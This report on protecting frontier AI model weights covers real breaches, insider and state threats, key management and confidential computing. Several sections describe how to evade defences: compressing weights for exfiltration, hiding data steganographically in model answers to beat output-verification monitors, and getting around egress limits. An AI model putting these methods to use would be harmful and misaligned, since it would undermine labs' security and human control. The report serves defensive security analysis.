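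The attacker started with a read-only key and ended up able to put malicious software on other people's computers. Limiting a key's permissions restricts what a thief can do with it directly, but the files it can still read may contain secrets that give the thief further access. A lab's chat logs, support emails and old training data are therefore almost as sensitive as a password store, unless someone has reliably removed the secrets from them.

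Some of Cursor's other barriers did work. It releases its own app from a separate code system, which the attacker never reached, and the keys that sign those releases stayed safe. Afterwards Cursor replaced all the credentials in use across its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure. It also restricted more of its service providers' networks so that a stolen credential would not work from an unexpected place.

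A break-in can also start with poisoned software. In March 2026 attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM, a free software package that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. Such packages are attractive targets because they often run on machines that hold API keys for several AI services. The tampered versions searched each machine for cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's developers traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically whenever they built their software. Attackers had already tampered with Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credential for publishing LiteLLM.

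Developers who installed the compromised versions of LiteLLM got them from the usual official source, so avoiding unofficial downloads would not have helped. If a lab installs such a package on a machine with access to model weights, the attacker's code runs there and can use the machine's service-account token. RAND treats unauthorised code and compromised suppliers as separate categories of attack, but they were two steps of the same attack in the LiteLLM case.

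### AI agents inside Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They said the agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) gives both companies' accounts.

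Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said the agents had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

Cathedral, a security startup, benefits if the break-in sounds dramatic, and Anthropic benefits if it sounds minor, but their accounts are mostly compatible. Anthropic says its business systems were separate from its model weights, as they should be. Access to internal messages can still be the start of a longer intrusion, since Midnight Blizzard found customers' secrets in such messages at Microsoft. Cathedral's agents stopped well before anyone could tell whether the same was possible at Anthropic.

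RAND measures attackers partly by how many people and months an operation takes, and its 2024 estimates assumed that people did most of the work. If AI agents can find a way into a lab's business systems in half a day, attackers with small teams can try many more vendors and accounts. Stealing weights takes further steps, and Cathedral's result is not evidence about those.

### Insiders

An insider already has valid credentials and may not need to steal any. On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng.

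Even if the accusation is true, it concerns only eavesdropping. A recording device can pick up plans, names and perhaps the occasional password, but it can't copy terabytes of weights. A spy would use it to learn which people and systems to go after next.

A better-documented case comes from Twitter. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said that Saudi officials had also recruited a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, who used the access his job gave him to look up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including those of dissidents. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before he could face trial.

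Criminals recruit insiders too. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support staff outside the United States to copy customers' data. Besides offering money, a state can appeal to employees' patriotism, threaten relatives in their home country, or promise them a safe place to live afterwards.

### The market in stolen AI access

The group that Fireworks blames is part of a growing trade known as LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes how criminals make money from it. A thief steals an API key or cloud credential from a company that pays for AI models. Resellers then sell access to those models, often at a discount, and the company gets the bill.

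Greig reports that Mandiant saw fraudulent charges on stolen AI accounts of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some victims' totals reached $1 million before they cut off access. The victims were in North and South America and the Asia-Pacific region, and included banks, retailers and transport companies. Attackers can run up a huge bill on a stolen AI account within hours, whereas older schemes that hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency use up resources gradually.

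Most of these credentials wouldn't help anyone steal a model, because a customer's API key doesn't give access to the weights. A credential for a cloud account can be much more dangerous if the company also keeps weights in that account.

The trade may matter more to labs because some criminal groups now concentrate on breaking in and pass the access to others who sell it. Google found that the attackers mainly wanted tokens and credentials that gave them a foothold in a victim's systems. A buyer could use that foothold for espionage as easily as for cheap AI, so a state could buy access to a lab's vendor instead of breaking in itself. This is an inference, as neither Google's report on the trade nor the Fireworks case documents such a sale.

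In September 2026, Google said that hacking groups linked to China were running AI inside cloud systems they had broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*). This gives the hackers the victim's computing power and makes their activity harder for outsiders to see.

This is evidence that hackers with links to a state can control and use valuable computers in other people's clouds. It isn't evidence that they have stolen a frontier model, since they can do this with open-weight models. But a group that had stolen weights could run them in a breached cloud without buying chips or using a data centre at home.

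### Routes that mainly states can use

A government can order a company to help it obtain credentials or keys. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. American law lets the government compel cloud providers to hand over foreigners' communications, and providers often have to keep such orders secret. A supplier under such an order might hand over a key or change a software update, and the lab would have no break-in to detect. No public evidence shows a government using this power to obtain a frontier lab's weights.

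States can also tamper with hardware on its way to the customer. A 2010 NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing hidden devices and sending the equipment on. Criminals could in principle do this too, but they would need to know which shipment to intercept, have access to the delivery company and get the parcel back on its way before anyone missed it. A lab that installed the altered equipment could expose the traffic passing through it even if the lab followed every rule about passwords.

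States may differ most from criminals in how long they can wait for results. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping to maintain XZ Utils, a free compression tool that is part of most Linux systems, and then hid a back door in it in early 2024. The back door would have let its maker run commands on many servers without a valid login. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, and he found the back door before most systems had installed it. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, but many security researchers suspect a state, since few criminals would do two years of unpaid work on a back door that might never earn them anything.

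## Can stolen access be turned into stolen weights?

An attacker with a stolen credential can do whatever its owner could do, which may not include reading the weights. To get a usable copy, the attacker has to find the files, obtain them in decrypted form, and move terabytes of data out of the lab's cloud before anyone stops the transfer.

Finding the files is probably the easiest part. Any account with permission to list storage areas and machines can do so through the control plane, and files that add up to terabytes stand out. Training leaves many saved copies, so the attacker also has to pick the right version. They will also want the code that runs the model.

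To get the decrypted weights, the attacker usually needs permission both to read the file and to use its key in the KMS. The attacker could instead take over an inference server, where the weights are already decrypted in the chips' memory unless the lab encrypts them there too.

The attacker then has to move the weights out of the cloud. Known state intrusions into cloud platforms have mostly involved much less data. Storm-0558 took about 60,000 emails from the State Department, which would come to 6 gigabytes at 100 kilobytes each. A large model's weights can take up more than 300 times as much.

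### How long the transfer takes

One trillion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can transfer them in about 4.4 hours. If the lab caps the rate at which data can leave its network (an egress limit) at 1 megabyte per second, the same transfer takes about 23 days.

An attacker who first compresses the file sixteenfold has only 125 gigabytes to move. Under the same limit, that takes about 35 hours, so the transfer could finish while the office is closed for the weekend.

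### How far a thief can shrink the file

The factor of 16 comes from Brown, Rivera and colleagues' *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026). They assume a remote attacker who already controls an inference server and can read the decrypted weights, but has to send them out over the network. They also assume the lab inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the stolen data inside the model's normal answers.

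AI companies compress models to run them more cheaply and need the compressed model to work straight away, but a thief can take an unusable file and repair it later. Brown and colleagues split the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest match from a short list of typical groups, so the file only had to record which match to use. They repeated this on the remaining errors up to four times. After rebuilding the model, they trained it further to recover what it had lost.

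The most thorough test of this compression used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. After the model was compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained on a billion tokens (here, fragments of words), its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model with random weights scored 25.6 percent after the same retraining, about what guessing would give, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights. The retraining used about 0.01 percent as much text as Qwen2's original training.

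However, the compressed model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its uncertainty about the next token rose from the equivalent of about 27 equally likely choices to about 40. The larger Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent on MMLU at 1.5 bits per weight. It received only a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller model, so the test can't show whether compression harms larger models more or whether they just need more retraining, which a state could afford.

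The factor of 16 is measured from a model stored at 16 bits per weight. Even from that starting point, compressing to 1.15 bits per weight shrinks the model by a factor of about 14. Companies often run models at 8 or 4 bits already, and a thief who found a 4-bit copy of the trillion-weight model would have to move 500 gigabytes instead of 2 terabytes. Compressing that copy to 1 bit per weight would shrink it only fourfold. The final file would still be 125 gigabytes, but less of the total reduction would come from the new method.

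The study's claim of compression by 100 times or more has much weaker support. It rests mainly on Llama-3-70B, which the method compressed to 0.1 bits per weight with little average numerical error. Nobody ran the compressed model through a full set of tests, and a small average error doesn't guarantee that a model still works. Even at 1.15 bits per weight, a good exam score is weak evidence that a stolen frontier model could still complete a long programming task.

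### Changing the weights to frustrate a thief

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights. The first was extra training that made the weights less alike and therefore harder to compress. This made the compressed weights only 3 to 10 percent larger, which would add at most about three and a half hours to a 35-hour transfer.

The second defence keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out, so the model gives the same answers but pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker can line the pieces up again by using mathematical properties of the weights that stay the same through every change. In a test on one layer of a model, they recovered useful weights after only tens of training steps. Recovering a whole model this way was much harder, so the defence might still slow a thief down.

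They thought most highly of the third, a forensic watermark. The lab hides a short code in the weights that records when and where it made that copy. Adding the code takes a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is an easy test, since their own method of repairing a stolen model used a billion tokens, and they did not deliberately try to remove the watermark. A watermark also helps only if the lab can examine the stolen weights. The lab might get that chance if a criminal sells them or posts them online, but not if a state keeps its copy on its own machines.

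### Egress limits at Anthropic

Anthropic has made the best-known attempt to use the large size of model weights to prevent their theft. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections for models that might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how much data can leave the environments where weights are kept. Security systems can block outgoing traffic when it is unusually heavy.

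Anthropic expected its limits on outbound data to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, even after compromising much of the company. It gave no figure for the limit, but setting one had already been useful because staff had to work out how data was leaving their systems. The company was still reducing the exceptions to its controls. It placed nation-state attackers outside the scope of ASL-3 and did not claim that these measures would stop them, though a slow connection hinders a state as much as anyone else.

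RAND recommends limits enforced in hardware from SL4 upwards. Its experts had a "heated debate" about the idea. Some thought rate limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate customers, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

### Ways around the limit

An egress limit of 1 megabyte per second still lets through 86 gigabytes a day, enough to copy 2 terabytes of weights every 23 days. The limit gives the lab time to notice the theft but won't stop it if nobody does. A patient attacker can also stay well below the limit and take longer.

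An attacker would find it harder to outwait a cap on the total data that ever leaves the protected data centre. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that such a cap might be possible because a lab's best model may not produce vastly more data in its lifetime than its weights take up. The lab could shrink the output by keeping a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, outside the data centre. If the weaker model can predict most of what the stronger one will write, the protected machines need to send only the corrections. The post suggests, optimistically, that these corrections might take 0.1 bits per token.

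Whether this would work depends on how much text the model produces. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, which is roughly 49 trillion tokens a year. At 0.1 bits per token, that is about 600 gigabytes, which is too little to carry a 2-terabyte file but nearly five times the 125 gigabytes of a compressed one. The post, written by someone who is not a security expert, puts the chance at about 25 percent that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to enter the building.

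A thief who can enter the data centre, or recruit someone who works there, doesn't need the network to steal the weights. A memory card smaller than a fingernail holds 125 gigabytes. Redwood Research suggests a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and staff work in groups of five who watch each other. These measures are feasible for a few protected sites, but a lab that rents machines from several cloud providers can't easily impose them on every provider.

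Attackers may also be able to avoid the lab's bandwidth limit by copying data to another account on the same cloud service, a method listed in MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. The data can stay on the provider's own network, where a meter on the lab's internet connection won't measure it. The lab therefore also has to control who has permission to share storage or backups with outside accounts.

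### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A lab that sells access to a model must let the model's answers leave its servers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate that this traffic often reaches hundreds of gigabytes a day. An attacker who controls the inference server can hide data in the answers. For example, when two words would fit a sentence about equally well, the attacker can use one to represent a 0 and the other a 1. The attacker then collects the answers through ordinary customer accounts and extracts the hidden bits.

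Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take for a model of 1.8 trillion weights. They divide the size of the file by the amount of data that the attacker's accounts receive each day and can use for hidden bits. At the top of their range, the attacker has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data. Their formula then gives these times:

| What each account receives per day | Full 16-bit weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
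|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

The type of output matters as much as the compression, so a lab could gain a lot by keeping its most valuable weights away from systems that send out images and sound. Compression by a factor of 32 also makes the model less capable. It leaves half a bit per weight, and the small Qwen model had already dropped to 48.4 percent on MMLU at 0.58 bits.

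The study assumes that the lab has a 0.1 percent chance of catching the attacker on any given day. For text alone, the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed is then about 1 in 400 with the full weights and 83 percent with the compressed ones. If the daily chance of detection is 1 percent, the attacker's chance with the compressed weights drops to 15 percent. Nobody knows the true daily chance of detection, and the study also assumes that a faster theft is no easier to spot than a slower one.

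A lab can check for data hidden in a model's answers by running the same prompt on a second, trusted server and comparing the results. Language models choose their words partly at random, but the random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed. Two servers using the same seed should therefore produce almost the same answer. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that this check could increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days.

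*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) makes that result look fragile. It turned the earlier method into an alarm and tested it on four models. The earlier work had not specified how to combine evidence from many answers, so this alarm was one interpretation of it. Tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic make honest servers disagree occasionally. In the main test, the alarm went off for all the honest traffic and missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed. The paper's new method, which accumulates evidence across answers, caught all of these attacks, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

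An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only where honest servers might disagree. On one model, the new method failed to detect such an attacker leaking 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers. At that rate, leaking a compressed trillion-weight model would take some 33 trillion tokens, or about eight months of OpenAI's total output at its early 2024 rate, and the attacker would have to receive all of it. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 6,300 words, and a thief who already had the encrypted weights would need only the key.

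### The public record

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The closest case since then is the breach at Fireworks AI. Intruders there reached some customers' incomplete weights, as 林 (2026) also reports in *警惕AI資安風險*.

However, RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In early 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both companies had already given the weights to outsiders, so these leaks are weak evidence of whether a state could get past a lab's defences.

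The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, partly because a state would keep its copy secret. Most long-running intrusions by skilled groups also go undiscovered for years, according to RAND. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Public silence is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model if such thefts rarely become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of a theft at 20 percent. If the public would have heard about a theft with a probability of 10 percent, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 18 percent. If the probability were 90 percent, the same silence should lower it to about 2 percent. Labs may notice a larger share of these thefts than of other espionage, because moving terabytes is more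 conspicuous than reading email, but a lab that noticed a theft might still not disclose it.

### Copying what a model can do

A competitor with an ordinary customer account can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In a method called distillation, the competitor asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and by having teams of developers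 share premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about this, which is a weaker claim than saying it gave the orders. Some details are also hard to reconcile. The advisory lists American models that it says DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025.

Egress limits don't prevent distillation, because ten billion tokens are only about 45 gigabytes of text and the lab sends them out willingly. NSA, CISA and FBI instead advise AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, share their findings with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The last measure risks giving worse answers to legitimate customers who are wrongly suspected.

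Distillation probably makes stealing weights less urgent for a state whose companies mainly want to catch up. But Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals, and the copier still has to pay for training. Distillation also works only on models the copier can query, so a state that wants an unreleased model still needs the weights.

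## How far does keeping keys in hardware help?

An encryption key is usually only 32 bytes long, far too small for an egress limit to stop it from being stolen. Cloud providers therefore keep their most important keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use keys internally and don't release them. This makes a key very hard to copy, but it does much less to stop an intruder who can get the HSM to use the key on their behalf.

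### How an HSM works

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer, often a card in a server, with its own processor, memory and source of random numbers. When an administrator asks for a new key, the HSM generates it internally and gives outside programs only a label for it. A program that needs a signature sends the HSM the data and the label, and the HSM calculates and returns the signature. If the program crashes, a snapshot of its memory may contain the label and the signature, but not the key.

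A large cloud has more keys than its HSMs can hold at once. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in its documentation that its KMS encrypts idle keys under a key that belongs to the HSMs, then writes the encrypted keys to long-term storage. The promise that keys never leave the hardware therefore means that they never leave it unencrypted.

Customers of a cloud KMS normally send requests to the KMS rather than directly to the HSMs. The KMS checks the caller's permissions and passes on the requests it accepts. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* explains that Google's KMS uses the company's general identity and access management system for these checks. The HSM can't distinguish an engineer's requests from those of a thief using the engineer's token.

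### What certification covers

Providers usually describe their HSMs by their rating under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption hardware and software. NIST, the standards institute that publishes it, defines four levels. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) summarises what each level requires of the casing and circuits. Level 1 requires only production-grade parts. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible traces. A Level 3 device needs a strong enclosure and must erase its unprotected keys as soon as someone opens a cover. A Level 4 device must also detect tampering anywhere on the enclosure and protect against deliberately caused faults, such as a brief disturbance of the power supply that makes a chip miscalculate.

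AWS uses Level 3 HSMs everywhere except China, where its HSMs follow Chinese rules. That rating helps against someone who removes an HSM from a data centre and tries to open it. The standard also covers the device's software and how its operators log in, but not the permissions a customer sets in the KMS.

### Encrypting a weights file

Suppose a training machine has produced a 2-terabyte weights file. Sending the whole file through an HSM would be impractical, because AWS's KMS encrypts at most 4 kilobytes per request and the file would take almost 500 million requests. Instead, the machine asks the KMS for a data key, which is 32 random bytes generated by an HSM. The KMS returns a readable copy of this key and a copy encrypted, or "wrapped", under a master key that stays in the HSM and that AWS calls a root key. The machine encrypts the file with the readable copy, erases that copy, and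 stores the wrapped one next to the file. This method is called envelope encryption.

To load the model later, an inference server has the KMS unwrap the data key, decrypts the file with it, and should then erase the key. Engineers could wrap the root key under another key, but AWS points out that one key at the top must always remain unencrypted. The HSM is used to protect that key.

What a thief can do depends on which part of this arrangement they control:

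| What the thief has | What they can get | What the lab can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A disk with the encrypted file and its wrapped data key | Nothing readable | Keep the thief from ever getting the data key |
| A credential for a service that may read the file and use its root key | The data key, and with it the weights | Cancel the credential, which stops new requests but doesn't take back the data key |
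| Administrator rights over the lab's KMS settings | The data key of every file whose wrapped key they can reach, and the power to lock the lab out | Remove the thief's permissions and re-encrypt the files |
| Control of the provider's KMS | The same for every customer whose root keys the provider holds | Little, until the provider has regained control |

A thief with only a disk would need about 10<sup>45</sup> years to guess a 32-byte key, even when testing a trillion trillion keys a second, but a thief with a service credential can avoid guessing the key by making one successful request.

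The root key remains in the HSM even if someone takes over the KMS, but a thief needs only the data key to decrypt the weights, and AWS notes that applications can export data keys for local use. Hardware therefore protects signing keys better than it protects weights. A forger who can only send requests to an HSM needs it for every new token. Defenders can stop new forgeries by cutting off access to the HSM, but this doesn't stop a thief who already has a data key from using it. Some services reduce this risk by releasing the data key only to a machine that can prove which software it is running.

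### Intruders who used keys they hadn't copied

The clearest case of misuse is from 2011. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An intruder got its systems to sign at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. The security company Fox-IT found that the signing keys were in HSMs, which staff had to activate with a smartcard. Some keys had apparently stayed active so that routine jobs could run unattended. Somebody then used the false Google certificate to intercept the connections of around 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which was bankrupt within weeks. Many people suspect a state was involved, but nobody has proved it.

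Stolen credentials have similarly exposed encrypted files. In 2019 an intruder obtained the temporary credentials of a service account at Capital One, an American bank, and copied data on about 106 million people from its cloud storage. The bank encrypted its data as standard practice, but admitted that the intruder's access had also enabled decryption.

### What it costs to limit misuse

Key rotation is the most familiar remedy, and it works much better for signing keys than for the keys that encrypt weights. When a KMS rotates a root key, it normally keeps the old version so that it can still open old files, and the files' data keys don't change. To make a stolen data key useless to someone who steals the file later, the lab has to encrypt the file again with a new key and delete every old copy. At 1 gigabyte per second, encrypting one 2-terabyte file again takes about half an hour, but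 a thousand saved copies of that size from training would take about 23 days.

Rotating keys can also cause outages. Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys by hand after an outage, but automation can cause them too. In March 2021, an automated system at Microsoft deleted a signing key that staff had marked to be kept, and many customers couldn't log in to Microsoft's services for hours. The Cyber Safety Review Board links a major outage that year to manual rotation, but doesn't say whether it was the same one.

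A lab can also give each root key a narrow scope. If every model has one root key for training, another for research and another for the public service, a credential stolen from the public service can't open the research copies. The fee for an extra key is trivial, but each key adds management work. Ten models in five settings on three clouds would need 150 root keys, each with its own list of permitted accounts. Staff have to keep those lists up to date, and when they're in a hurry they may be tempted to give one account access to everything.

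Rate limits on the KMS do little to protect model weights, because a thief may need only one data key. The lab could split the weights file into 2,000 pieces and encrypt each with its own data key, but a legitimate inference server also needs all 2,000 keys whenever it starts. A limit low enough to delay the thief would also delay the server, and thousands of servers may request keys at once after a power failure. Rate limits are more useful for customer records or chat logs, because each record or log can have its own key and few legitimate programs need all the keys in a short time.

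Quorum approval means that the HSM executes a command only if several people have signed it. AWS says it gives each KMS operator a hardware token for authenticating their actions, and the design in AWS (2016) already included quorum-signed commands. Quorum approval works for rare operations, such as changing who administers the HSMs, but is impractical for routine ones. If a lab started 1,000 inference servers a day and two people each spent a minute approving every start, the approvals would take about 33 hours of work a day.

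Even rare signing ceremonies can go wrong. The organisation that manages the internet's domain names keeps its top-level signing key in HSMs, and several trusted people must attend whenever it uses the key. In February 2020, it postponed a signing by several days because a safe wouldn't open.

Customer-held keys are meant to protect against the provider, or against someone who has broken into it. The name covers two different arrangements. A customer may generate a key and upload a copy to the provider's KMS, which gives the customer a backup but leaves the provider able to use the key. Or the customer may keep the key outside the provider's cloud, so the KMS must contact the customer's system each time it unwraps something. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service overview* suggests such external keys for a customer's most sensitive data.

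If the lab keeps its root key outside the cloud provider's key management service (KMS), a government can't get that key by ordering the provider to hand over everything in the KMS. The lab can also refuse all further requests to use the key. But the lab has to approve requests from its own cloud servers or the model won't run. An attacker who controls those servers can wait for a legitimate request and take the data key when it arrives.

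The lab also becomes responsible for keeping the external system running. A key system that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, during which no new inference server can decrypt the weights. If the lab loses the key, it loses every file that depends on that key. And a state may find a lab's own HSMs easier to attack than Amazon's or Google's.

### Faults in HSMs and key services

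Attackers can sometimes copy a key from an HSM without opening it. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge University extracted keys from IBM's 4758, whose hardware had the highest rating under an earlier version of the FIPS standard. They sent its banking software a combination of permitted commands that the designers hadn't foreseen, then completed the attack with a circuit board that cost about $1,000. A bank employee with access to the device and the right permission could have done the same.

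In 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, reported more serious flaws in another manufacturer's HSM. They showed that they could take over the HSM remotely without logging in, read all its keys, and install a back door that survived software updates. The manufacturer fixed the flaws. However, operators may hesitate to install such fixes because a FIPS certificate applies only to particular versions of a device's hardware and software, so an urgent update can leave them with an uncertified device.

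The permission system that protects the keys can also give people more access than a lab expects. Microsoft described Azure's Key Vault Contributor, an administrative role, as having no access to the keys and other secrets in a vault. In December 2024 the security company Datadog pointed out that in some set-ups people with this role could add themselves to the vault's access list. Microsoft then corrected the description. No HSM had failed, but a lab that trusted the original wording might have given the role to dozens of people.

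HSMs are still worth using despite these cases. Finding a new flaw in one takes rare skill, whereas copying a key from an ordinary server's memory may take only administrator rights. But a state has people with that skill, and the same HSM model may protect keys at many companies.

### Microsoft's signing keys after Storm-0558

Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, announced in November 2023, included a plan to keep identity signing keys in hardware security modules (HSMs) and encrypt them even during use, SecurityWeek reported. In September 2024, Microsoft announced that it had moved the keys that sign access tokens for its consumer and enterprise systems to its own HSM service. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* quotes the company as saying that it now generates, stores and automatically rotates these keys there, in both its public and US government clouds.

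Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) says that, besides HSMs, the company uses a Windows feature that isolates part of a machine's memory from the rest of the operating system. By April 2025 it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which are rented computers whose memory the cloud operator is not supposed to be able to read. The enterprise service took longer, and in November 2025 Microsoft reported that about 95 percent of Entra ID's signing machines had moved.

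That figure counts machines, not keys. Microsoft uses isolated memory as well as HSMs, which suggests that at least some keys are outside the HSMs while the machines sign with them. Scale is a likely reason, since Microsoft has more than a billion customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended HSMs "where feasible" but accepted that traditional ones may not be viable for the largest systems. In that case, it still wanted providers to isolate keys and release them as little as possible. Microsoft now also builds HSM chips of its own design into Azure's infrastructure, partly to avoid the delay of contacting a separate device.

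Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, reports progress on related problems but doesn't update the 95 percent figure. Microsoft had removed 1.4 million unused applications of the kind that Midnight Blizzard exploited. It had also isolated 98.7 percent of the credentials that an intruder could use to cross internal boundaries, up from about 94 percent in April 2025. The remaining 1.3 percent could be a handful of credentials or many thousands, and an intruder may need only one. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the initiative's objectives had reached their target, three were nearing completion and twelve had made significant progress. By April 2025, the whole initiative, of which key protection is a small part, had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months.

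These changes would probably have stopped Storm-0558. Automatic rotation is the safest bet, since the stolen key was about seven years old.

HSMs would have helped against only some of the ways the group might have got the key. If the key leaked in a crash dump, or an insider copied it when Microsoft created it, generating and keeping it in an HSM would have prevented the theft. Moving the 2016 key into an HSM after someone had copied it would not have helped. Microsoft says its improvements address the methods it suspects, but it doesn't know which one the group used.

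If the group had been able to use the key but not copy it, the attack would at least have been harder to hide. The Board reports that Microsoft obtained the malware the group used to sign its tokens, so the group evidently had its own copy of the key. Without a copy, it would have had to send every forged token through Microsoft's signing service, which could have recorded each request.

Keeping keys in hardware would not have fixed the mail system's failure to reject a consumer key. Microsoft is addressing that failure with shared code for checking tokens, which by November 2025 handled more than 94 percent of Entra ID tokens inside the company, up from 90 percent in April. In a separate effort, Microsoft is checking tokens against stored records, as Google does, and has reported "high coverage for critical tokens."

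Microsoft announced the move of Entra ID's signing keys into HSMs ten months before Mollema found the flaw in July 2025. The move didn't protect against that flaw, because an attacker could exploit it without stealing a key.

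## Can weights be protected while a model is running?

Encryption protects a weights file only until an inference server decrypts it into the memory of its AI chips. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a running model's weights might be readable by the provider's host software, another customer on the same hardware, or someone with physical access to the machine. An intruder who controls the host doesn't need the encrypted file, the data key or KMS permissions to read the weights from memory.

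Confidential computing, the main attempt to close this gap, isolates a running program from the people and software that operate the machine.

### How a protected machine gets its key

Suppose a lab runs a model on a rented server. The cloud provider's host software starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a physical one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host software never has. It also calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia's AI chips start in their own confidential mode and set up shared keys with the virtual machine to encrypt the traffic between them.

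The processor then signs an attestation, a statement containing the fingerprint, with a key that Intel or AMD vouches for. The AI chips sign their own attestations. The virtual machine sends all of these to the lab's key service, which checks the signatures and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved software. The service also checks that the attestations contain a random number it has just issued, so that nobody can reuse old ones. If these checks pass, the service sends the data key in a form that only this virtual machine can decrypt. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips over the encrypted connection.

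An intruder who copies the virtual machine's memory from the host now gets only encrypted data. Stolen credentials also become less useful, because a thief who starts their own program with a valid service-account token no longer gets the data key.

Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in the AI chips' memory too. But *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) and *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) both say that access controls protect this memory and that the weights in it are unencrypted. Nvidia's largest AI chips have their memory inside the same package as the processor, which makes it much harder to tap than a memory module in a slot. Encrypting the chips' memory is possible in principle. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for small devices that keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside the chip that uses them.

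### Who still has to be trusted

If confidential computing works as intended, the lab no longer has to trust the cloud provider's staff or host software to keep the weights secret, although either can still switch the machine off.

The lab still has to trust the chip makers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential mode, notes that most of the mode's components are closed. They are inside the chips, or Nvidia distributes them without source code, so outsiders can't fully check them for mistakes or back doors.

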